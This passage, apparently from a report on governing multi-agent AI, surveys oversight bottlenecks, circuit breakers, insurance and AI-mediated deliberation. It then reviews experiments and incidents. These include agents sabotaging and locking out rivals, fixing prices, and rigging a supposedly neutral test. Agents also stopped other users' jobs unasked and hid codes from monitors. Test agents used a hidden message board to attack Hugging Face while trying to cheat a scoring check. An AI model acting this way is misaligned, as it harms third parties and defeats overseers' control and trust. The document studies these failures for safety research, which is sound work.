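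If 1,000 agents each ask for approval ten times a day, and a reviewer spends two minutes on each request, the company needs about 42 reviewers working eight-hour days. A smaller team will start approving requests without reading them properly. Reid and colleagues cite research on how people come to over-trust automated output, tire of repeated requests and eventually lose the skill to judge them. This can go unnoticed for a long time because the approvals still arrive.

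The usual answer is to sort requests by risk. Software approves small, reversible actions and sends people only those that are large, irreversible or unusual. If 2% of the requests qualify, one reviewer can handle all 200. Reid and colleagues would also set a maximum load per reviewer and slow or pause agents when requests exceed it. Managers can check whether the reviews work by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

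Sorting requests by risk has a serious weakness because it judges them one at a time. Each household's change of energy supplier is small and reversible, so none would reach a reviewer. Detecting a pattern across many such changes takes software that watches the whole population, and people then depend on that software. Tomašev and colleagues think weaker AI systems may be able to help oversee stronger ones, but say this needs more research.

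Reviewers may also be unable to read the codes agents develop among themselves, which is a bigger problem if the agents are hiding something. Rewording every message before delivery blocks many hidden signals, but not all. Training agents to satisfy the monitor could make things worse, since they may learn to hide the behaviour it flags instead of stopping it.

### Rules that change more slowly than the agents

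A rule or a test can go out of date within months. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the share of servers supplying agents with tools that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Tests also go out of date because other agents adapt, as in the restaurant booking example.

Regulators could at least get newer information. Hadfield and colleagues want AI companies to publish a "model deployment card", perhaps every quarter, that reports how their models behave in use, including any attempts to escape or collude. These reports would help regulators revise rules, but they can't stop a cascade that lasts ten minutes. To do that, a market's rules can require a delay between an agent's decision and its effect, or set automatic responses in advance.

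### Circuit breakers

Stock exchanges already have automatic rules, called circuit breakers, that pause trading when prices move too far too fast. In the 2010 Flash Crash, to which automated trading contributed, US shares temporarily lost about $1 trillion in value. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar rules for agent markets, with responses that range from slowing particular agents to pausing the whole market. They list possible triggers without tying each to a response. One way to combine their list with the limits on single agents that Reid and colleagues suggest would be:

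| Level | What the operator measures | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Its rate of actions, its spending and its use of tools | The agent slows down or stops |
| Part of the market | Sudden growth in transactions, or many agents making the same move | Higher fees or limits on how often agents can act |
| Whole market | One group taking an unusual share of resources, or new tools appearing unusually fast | A pause in all non-essential activity |

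In the energy example, the operator would count how many agents switch supplier each minute and how many choose the same one. If both numbers jumped, it could limit each household to one switch a day. This would break the cycle but still let people leave a bad supplier. A full pause would be reserved for disturbances that spread further, and would end once people understood the problem and, if necessary, had contained it.

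Setting the threshold is difficult. An operator that checks once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day. If ordinary fluctuations cross the threshold once in 1,000 checks, the market will pause needlessly more than once a day. A threshold crossed by ordinary fluctuations only once in 100,000 checks produces a false alarm about every 69 days, but it also lets a real cascade run longer before the market pauses. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for honest businesses to plan or to argue afterwards that a pause was unjustified.

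Circuit breakers also need someone who can see the whole market. A marketplace operator can require companies to share data, but the open internet has no such operator. If trouble spreads through several marketplaces, pausing one won't contain it. According to Reid and colleagues, no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

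### Liability, insurance and certificates

Liability gives owners a reason to buy insurance and to prevent harm before any circuit breaker trips. Tomašev and colleagues want insurers to charge according to risk and keep poorly controlled agents out of the market.

If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 million loss, the expected annual loss is $2,000, and the insurance premium has to be at least that much. If a reliable shutdown system cuts the chance to 1 in 4,000, the expected loss falls to $500, and the owner can save about $1,500 a year in premiums by installing one. The insurer's pricing gives the owner a financial reason to make the agent safer, without a regulator having to specify the technology.

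But the insurer has little history from which to estimate those chances. Agents that share a model are a further problem, because a single flaw could affect them all at once. A thousand such policies bring in $2 million a year, enough for the one claim the insurer expects, but claims on all of them would come to $2 billion. Private insurance therefore looks better suited to isolated accidents than to the system-wide failures that set groups of agents apart.

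Certificates could give insurers and customers some of the information they lack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) defines certification as making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it has. A certificate might state that an agent cannot move money, and the certifier would revoke the certificate if an update changed that. Tomašev and colleagues want periodic recertification as tests improve. But even a current certificate describes only one agent, and a group of individually safe agents can be unsafe.

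Some politicians want to make agents themselves legally responsible. Argentina's President Javier Milei has proposed a law that would let people own companies run entirely by AI agents, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026. Hadfield and colleagues see some advantages, since a business might be more willing to deal with an agent it could sue. But they doubt accountability requires this change and warn that owners could use it to escape liability. If an AI-run company with $1,000 in the bank causes a $1 million loss, the right to sue it is worth very little. Compulsory insurance or liability for the owners would fix this, but would also put the responsibility back on the owners.

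### What official bodies ask for and what the law requires

Expert groups in 2026 asked for much the same things. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, brought 40 experts together at a conference in Paris, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). That September, the foundation's *New Memo* announced the resulting memo on principles and thresholds for governing multi-agent AI. The memo calls for standard agent IDs and model registries, tests of how agents behave with other systems, and continuous monitoring that can contain problems automatically. It also calls for incident reporting, and for liability, insurance and procurement standards that reward good behaviour.

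*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes. Its research priorities include monitoring groups of deployed agents for coordinated misuse, testing several agents together by attacking them, and developing ways to trace agents' actions. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including interruptibility, human oversight and "multi-agent stability". The contributors acknowledge that practice is less mature for multi-agent systems than for some other principles.

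In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten come home with a catch. If the ten face no consequences, fewer boats will turn back next time. They conclude that shaping the conditions in which agents interact deserves as much investment as aligning each family of models.

None of these documents is binding. Casper and Mindermann describe theirs as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", and the Australian report does not commit the government to anything. The Argentine and Delaware plans were still proposals in August 2026.

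The laws that bind the owners of agents are largely general ones. Hadfield and colleagues argue that courts can already use the law on civil wrongs, property and companies to hold people accountable for their agents. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024 and applied in stages, adds specific duties for those who provide or deploy an AI system. These duties are better suited to harm caused by one system than to harm that arises from interactions between several companies' agents.

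### AI that helps people govern

Experts wrote all of these proposals, and most people affected by AI agents will never attend a workshop about them. AI could make it easier to consult the public. With the online tool Pol.is, people vote on short statements and software maps the groups that vote alike. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement from participants' written opinions and revises it after they criticise it. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to the P2P Foundation's *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*. This is good evidence that AI can write a statement a group likes, but it doesn't show that the group then makes a better decision.

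Political incentives may be a bigger obstacle than the technology. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* reports that 57 participants at a workshop on AI and democracy cast 1,165 votes on 33 statements. They agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail once they meet real political incentives. They disagreed most with the prediction that by 2036 people will be better off leaving decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want. The participants were not a representative sample of the public, but if anything one would expect them to be optimistic about such tools.

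These tools still need people to turn up, read and write. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative, a public website where AI agents deliberate on their users' behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions, joins those where it judges it knows enough, and writes an opinion. Agents can also propose joint statements. Every agent ranks all the proposals, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

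By the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (1 means identical in direction). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic was influencing what the agents wrote. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the repeated opening is hard to explain otherwise.

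Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using ten of the deliberations. Two AI judges assessed whether each statement represented the agents better than a plain AI summary did, and how specific it was. The first figure in each cell comes from a GPT model and the second from a Claude model:

| How the statement was produced | Better than the plain summary | Specific enough to act on (1 to 5) |
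|---|---|---|
| Agents proposed and ranked statements | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One AI model wrote it, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

The researchers conclude that statements become vaguer as they become more representative. The GPT judge's figures strongly support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statement almost as representative as the agents' own choice. Both judges worked from the agents' notes and opinions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the users would have felt represented.

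Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one, even though the site sent weekly emails about the actions most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suggest in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check when the outcome changes nothing. When a user did correct the agent's notes, the correction applied only to future discussions, so an active agent could leave many old mistakes for its user to find one by one.

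### Whether delegation still counts as consent

Low and Duys accept that an agent can predict what people want without having their permission to act. Their users chose to have an agent but might not know which discussions it had joined. If they never correct it, the agent increasingly reflects the company that built its model, and the system only looks participatory. Deliberation is also supposed to change people's minds, but when agents do the arguing, the people they represent may never hear the reasons and may lose the habit of arguing for themselves.

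Low and Duys reply that they want to target decisions that people are now left out of because including them costs too much. This is convincing in some cases. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) considers people who own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes with little idea of what each investor wants. An imperfect agent that has at least asked the investors might well do better. The reply is less convincing for a council that now holds public meetings and could use cheap agents as a reason to stop. That would be one small way for people to gradually lose influence.

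A council could require people to confirm what their agents said before it counts. That would restore much of the consent but also bring back the limit on human attention that the agents were meant to remove.

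## What happens when present-day agents are put together

The rules and oversight described so far rest largely on expectations about how agents will behave in groups. Researchers can test those expectations by putting agents together and observing them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published on August 13, 2026, describes the broadest set of experiments. They used the company's Claude models, which come in several sizes. Mythos models are the most capable, followed by Opus and then Sonnet. Other researchers have tested models from several companies. Real incidents also provide evidence, above all the cyberattack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

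### Agents with the same goal

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Anthropic compared this setup with a simpler one, in which agents worked independently and each searched an assigned part of the code.

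With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. Only 12 flaws were in both sets, so the independent agents found 9 that the group's much larger search missed.

Teamwork may not account for all of the twelvefold difference between these totals, because the group also used more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) and could search anywhere. The group used 27 million tokens and found about 9.9 flaws per million, while the independent agents used 6.5 million and found about 3.2 per million. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Without those flaws, the group's rate falls to about 4.9 per million, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis. This rate is rough, because the 27 million tokens include those the group used to search outside the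 core directories.

The group's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such groups to beat uncoordinated searches in future, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of being free to choose where to look.

Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the others' work. Writing a large program is harder to divide, since each part has to fit the others. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Every game was bad, with a baffling interface and a pace that no human player could follow. It made little difference whether the agents formed their own teams, had assigned roles or took orders from one agent designated as chief executive.

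The models coordinated in different ways, however. In groups of 80, Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code and Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted. Their game was no better, so these results measure how smoothly the agents combined their changes more than how useful their work was.

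Another experiment tested whether groups can pool what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined, favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the task was not too hard for the models.

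People make the same mistake, as Anthropic notes. They spend meetings on what everyone already knows, and either keep quiet about what only they know or drop it once a consensus forms. But making agents trust one another more would also make them easier to deceive. In one Anthropic test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could have identified the liar, but nobody had warned it that any of them might be unreliable.

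Yadav (2026) told eight widely used models to maximise their group's success, but some withheld useful facts from other agents even though they had nothing to gain. Under identical conditions, the best groups reached about 80% of the maximum score and others stayed below 20%.

### One agent for each user

In those experiments the agents all had the same task. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, instead gave each agent its own user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers each want a fix included in a piece of software before a deadline. In the third, patients need urgent appointments at a clinic that is already full. For each setting, Paliskara and colleagues compared a team of agents that could message one another with a coordinator, a single agent that served everybody.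 The table gives the results for two Claude models:

| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | Value of included fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

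In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Much of this loss looks like miscoordination. In the computing budget task, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen. The researchers think no agent took responsibility for deciding which jobs mattered most. In the group meal and trip tasks, other agents nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering only 47 to 67% of the time. A software check that blocked orders until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases, but 46% succeeded when the researchers reran them without it.

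More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message one another succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for agents that shared only the calendar and patient notes.

Some agents also stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without their agreement. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it about once in every two runs, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value, because it freed the budget for more important work. Whether that is better depends on how much weight one gives to the researchers whose computing jobs were affected.

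Separate agents don't have to do worse. In the computing budget experiment, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then beat the coordinator. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking patients the same day raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95.3%, although they might also have helped the coordinator. But somebody has to appoint the lead or write the instructions, and agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may have neither.

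### Three agents and one program

Anthropic also tested agents whose tasks were incompatible. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. The researchers watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each model.

Whichever model they ran on, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work and protected their own, using increasingly aggressive methods. Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In other runs the agents agreed on a truce, typically after realising that their rivals were following different instructions and weren't hostile. They then repaired the damage, sometimes apologised, and asked a human to decide.

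With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because in some runs with Mythos models, one agent first won by force and later gave the others their access back.

Some of the settlements are also odd from the users' point of view. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language performed best. In one of these, an agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. This solved the horizontal problem between the agents but created a vertical one between agents and users, because nobody had asked the two losing users whether they accepted the contest.

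Different users could easily give three agents these instructions, though no single user would knowingly do so, and Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. The experiment is still close to a worst case, because only one agent could fully succeed and no human stepped in.

### Fishing from the same lake

Conflict can also build up gradually, when everyone takes a little too much from something they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the GovSim simulation. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit.

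Five agents can therefore catch 10 tons each a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 in the second month and 40 in the third. Trying to catch 12 tons each again would then empty the lake, so even a selfish agent should want to avoid overfishing.

Piatti and colleagues ran the simulation with 15 models and added two equivalent settings, a shared pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of its runs, while most models never managed it. When the researchers introduced a newcomer that cared only about its own profit, GPT-4o's figure dropped to 33.3%. Conversation between agents reduced overuse by 21%. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor reasoning about long-term effects, and groups lasted longer when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone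 did the same. These models are now old, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim gives every agent the same role and the same right to fish, whereas people who share real resources often have unequal roles and rights.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a newer version in which agents wrote their own laws as short computer programs, previewed what each law would do, and voted. An enacted law took effect automatically and could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round to survive. Rehm ran 40 games per condition, five with each of eight models.

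When fish were plentiful, the group lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving in 52.5% of games without self-government and 75% of games with it. The gain is promising, but it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Rehm made. In another version, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units per round, enough for four of the five agents. Groups with laws succeeded in one of 40 games, and groups without laws in none.

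Expelling one agent would have saved the rest, and the agents often proposed it. But across all the standard games, they passed only 1.6% of the expulsion laws whose preview named the agent that would go. To find out why, Rehm put variants of one law to a vote. The law passed 8% of the time if the preview named an agent that would leave at once, and 55% if the expulsion would happen in a later round. Showing voters the full program didn't close this gap, even though most of them described the expulsion in their own words.

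Under scarcity, letting the agents reason at greater length raised success to 11 games out of 40, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start. But every success with longer reasoning involved removing members, which Rehm doesn't count as starvation, while all five agents survived in ten of the 11 successes with the reserve. The experiment supports letting agents make rules for ordinary shortages, but it also means that whoever designs the ballot or provides the reserve greatly influences what the agents decide.

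### Price-fixing and a hidden message board

The agents in the experiments above mostly cooperated too little, but those in Anthropic's pricing experiment had the opposite problem. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

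Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Identical prices can also result from competition, when sellers undercut one another down to cost. Anthropic classes the matching as collusion but doesn't report how far prices rose, so it's unclear how much buyers would have lost.

The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a hidden message board and exchanged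 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of these agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they tried to cheat by using Hugging Face's systems to find out how OpenAI scored the test. Much of this effort was pointless because they were trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running.

The agents were well organised in some ways. One of them sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed work on to others. They developed rules for who controlled a shared resource and who could veto a step, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, they developed a way to sign messages. They were also careless. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether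 it was ethical, but METR found only one that refused to take part for that reason.

### Agents that gave up their own task

Some agents risked or abandoned their own chance of success to get information for the group. Others looked for agents near the end of their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer. One agent still had a large budget and questioned whether ending its run was a good trade, but it agreed after other agents urged it on. In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reported these cases as a form of self-sacrifice.

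That description needs qualification. Several of the volunteers, including the one with the large budget, believed they had already disqualified themselves and were therefore giving up very little. Another agent planned an experiment for the group but cancelled it after working out that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit. Still, agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemmas described earlier, by contrast, language models always defected. How much a model cooperates may therefore depend heavily on how it understands the situation. Rehm's results also suggest this, since adding a single sentence could raise how often agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%.

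Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offered i24NEWS three possible explanations. Models trained to be agreeable may give in to pressure from other agents, they may imitate the solidarity they have read about in human writing, or their training may have rewarded group success. The third explanation has more direct evidence. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain kinds of training. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's August 2026 review, Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to take orders from an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, played an important part.

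METR openly describes a serious weakness in its account. AI agents did most of the analysis because the records were far too long for three people to read in six days. These analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The number of messages is probably reliable, but the claims about motives are less so.

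### Two other incidents

Anderson reviews two more cases, both from cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Agents running on Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. They also used public websites to coordinate with agents in other test runs, though the runs were meant to be separate.

In the other case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Claude for espionage. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and then gave them to different Claude agents. This fits the definition of collusion only loosely, because an agent that sees one harmless-looking piece may not know it is helping with an attack. Anderson concludes more broadly that checking each agent separately can miss what they do together.

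Anderson also warns that training against one kind of failure can cause another. Agents that learn to defer to a group may join it in doing harm, while agents that learn to resist others may fight them. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Anthropic blamed this training, along with some training for business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8.

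### Whether more capable models cooperate better

More capable models often do better at the parts of cooperation that depend mainly on understanding. Mythos 5 was much better than the other models at pooling information, and newer Claude models were better at noticing lies. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models sustained the resource more often in GovSim. These results partly support Hammond and colleagues' prediction that miscoordination will decline as agents improve.

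But more capable models do not always work together better. Yadav found that capability did not predict how well groups worked together. In the game-building experiment, Sonnet 5 agents collaborated better than agents running on the larger Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. When the clinic's patients gave all their information in one call, Sonnet 5's team succeeded 85.2% of the time and Opus 5's team 71.1%, because Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In one study mentioned earlier, models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less.

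Greater capability can both help and harm in a conflict. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce, but Anthropic found that its most capable models could take forceful action more quickly and often did so before making peace. Greater skill seems mostly to make collusion more dangerous. METR believes that the agents on the message board achieved things together that no single agent of similar ability could have. A less capable group would probably have done less damage.

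### Groups made of copies

Nearly all the agents in these groups were copies of one model or of closely related models. In OpenAI's incident, about 95% of the agents ran on one unreleased research model. Anthropic found that copies behave very similarly. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. Agents in a writing workshop were given no guidance on subject, and they repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

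The same habit can do damage. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they all tried to get ahead by sending requests as fast as possible. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. In repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, copies settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which left them all with fewer points.

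Suppose 100 agents each have a 5% chance of making a certain mistake. If their choices are unrelated, about five will make the mistake, and the others can probably cope. If they are perfect copies in identical situations, there is a 5% chance that all of them will make the mistake and a 95% chance that none will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a market or power grid might survive the first case and not the second. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a model from a different family.

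Models may also treat copies of themselves differently from other models. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested how far five models acted as if they cared about other models' welfare. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did this more for models of their own family. This could help models of the same family cooperate on useful work, but it could also make them more willing to help one that misbehaves. The tests measured only behaviour, which can't establish that the models really care, and Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether anything similar explains what the OpenAI agents did.

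These results matter outside the experiments too. Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more, because they will have different instructions, histories and developers. But if a few companies supply most of the agents, many people will still be relying on near-copies. The experiments leave largely open how groups behave when their agents come from several developers. Such groups might avoid mistakes that copies would all make, but their agents might also find it harder to understand one another. How likely large numbers of agents are to act as one depends on more than their similarity, and the theory of collusion addresses that question directly.

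### From staged settings to real ones

The percentages in these experiments shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the researchers deliberately built situations in which something could go wrong: shared evidence that points to the wrong answer, a budget too small for everybody, three instructions that can't all be carried out. Small details, such as whether an agent had to read its messages before placing an order, also changed the results a great deal. Real users might choose better or worse settings than the researchers did.

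The experiments also leave out much of what makes people behave well. Agents in Anthropic's tests had no reputation to lose and couldn't take disputes to court. But they also didn't face the determined criminals and long chains of unfamiliar agents they would meet on the open internet, and it's hard to say which omission matters more.

The experiments can show that a failure is possible with current models and fairly ordinary instructions. For example, Anthropic's pricing agents colluded without being asked to. The comparisons are more informative than the percentages. When only the number of agents or the wording of a ballot changes, a large difference in the result is good evidence that the number or wording matters, at least for those models.

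The incidents are more realistic, but they too happened in unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off some monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and many of the agents had days to work on an impossible task. The damage was still real, and it affected a company that had nothing to do with the test. Incidents also become public because something went wrong, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how many groups of agents work without trouble.

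## The safety case for many systems over one

Groups of today's AI agents can lose messages, sabotage one another's work and fix prices. People who still think many AI systems would be safer than one are comparing them with a monolithic design, in which a single system under a single principal holds most of the relevant capability and power. If that system had the wrong goals, or the wrong person controlled it, everyone else might be too weak to stop it. A distributed design spreads capability over many systems with separate roles or principals, none of which can decide outcomes alone. Its supporters' several reasons for thinking it safer rest on quite different assumptions.

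### Messages that people can inspect

People can observe interactions between agents more easily than the reasoning inside a model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a multi-agent system may therefore be a "more governable substrate". Overseers would regulate recorded interactions instead of aligning a reasoning process they can't observe directly.

An investor who asks a single AI system for a report on a company sees only her request and the result. If the work is divided among four agents, one finds the filings, another extracts the revenue figures, a third calculates the trend and a fourth writes the report. Software can then log and check the three handovers between them, and an investigator can find the step where a wrong figure first appeared.

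The handovers are also places to put controls. Tomašev and colleagues would divide their market into compartments. An agent that runs code would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway to reach one that holds data. If an agent suddenly began creating new agents much faster, or scores on standard tests jumped, the market would automatically isolate the agents involved and ration their computing power. In an emergency, operators could switch off whole classes of tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves.

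All this assumes that agents need one another to do harm. An agent that can do it alone doesn't have to send a suspicious message first. It also assumes that the messages are readable, which may not remain true. Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects the parts of a large AI organisation to exchange their internal states directly instead of words. A log of such exchanges might be as hard to interpret as the inside of a single model.

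Splitting capability across many systems can also hide it. Testers can examine a single system to find out how capable it is, but there may be no clear moment when many narrower agents working together become generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not recognise such a "patchwork AGI" at first. They suggest tracking which tasks groups of agents can do that no member can do alone, and looking for clusters of agents that keep working together closely.

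This argument does not require more than one principal, because the retailer with a thousand agents could log their messages and divide them into compartments just as well. The argument supports building AI from separable parts, but it has no bearing on who should own them.

### Room for mistakes

The designers of a single dominant system have to get its goals right the first time. Millidge points out that in a world of many systems with roughly equal power, the designers of the second and third systems can learn from the faults of the first. He gives the example of GPT-4, which he thinks alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align if they had never seen it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error with earlier models, developers found methods that worked reasonably well.

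Millidge also expects less pressure to cut corners, because developers would not be racing for permanent control of the world. A developer that would lose only some market share by finishing a few months later can take the time to test its system properly.

A distributed design may also limit the damage from each mistake. Millidge compares a misaligned system to a criminal in a mostly law-abiding society, whom the rest of society can contain. An attacker who takes over one system also controls only that one. Some secure operating systems, such as seL4, already work on this principle. They give each component access only to what it needs, so breaking into one doesn't give an attacker control of the rest.

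Many AI systems can contain a misaligned one only if enough of them are aligned and attack is not much easier than defence. People must also survive the first mistake to learn from it. Having many systems does not guarantee any of these conditions.

Competition could also undo some of the benefit. Millidge notes that an AI system that devotes resources to helping people may grow more slowly than one that devotes everything to its own expansion. Suppose two systems start with equal resources, and the selfish one grows by 10% a year while the helpful one grows by 9%. After 100 years, the helpful system's share of their combined resources has fallen from 50% to 29%. So even if new systems are better aligned than old ones, the aligned ones might still lose influence. Millidge regards the question as wide open, and gave a talk, *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), on how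 human values might survive among many competing AIs.

### Ten systems with a 10% chance each

*The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, compares unipolar outcomes, in which one actor holds decisive power, with multipolar ones, in which several do. In their thought experiment, each new artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single superintelligence would then have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, while in a very large population of superintelligences, about 10% would be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity is more likely to survive in the multipolar case.

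If each of ten systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that all of them are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one is aligned is therefore about 65%, compared with 10% for a single system.

Much of that gain disappears if the systems tend to fail together. Suppose the developers of all ten systems use the same training method, which has a 10% chance of working. Either all ten systems are aligned or none are, so the chance of having at least one aligned system is still 10%. An intermediate case may be more realistic. If three developers built the ten systems, and each developer's systems succeed or fail together, the chance is 1 - 0.9³, or about 27%.

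The 65% figure also assumes that one aligned system can protect people from nine misaligned ones. The next table gives the chance of having enough aligned systems if it takes more than one:

| Aligned systems needed | Ten systems with unrelated failures | Ten systems with one shared cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 (a majority) | 0.015% | 10% |

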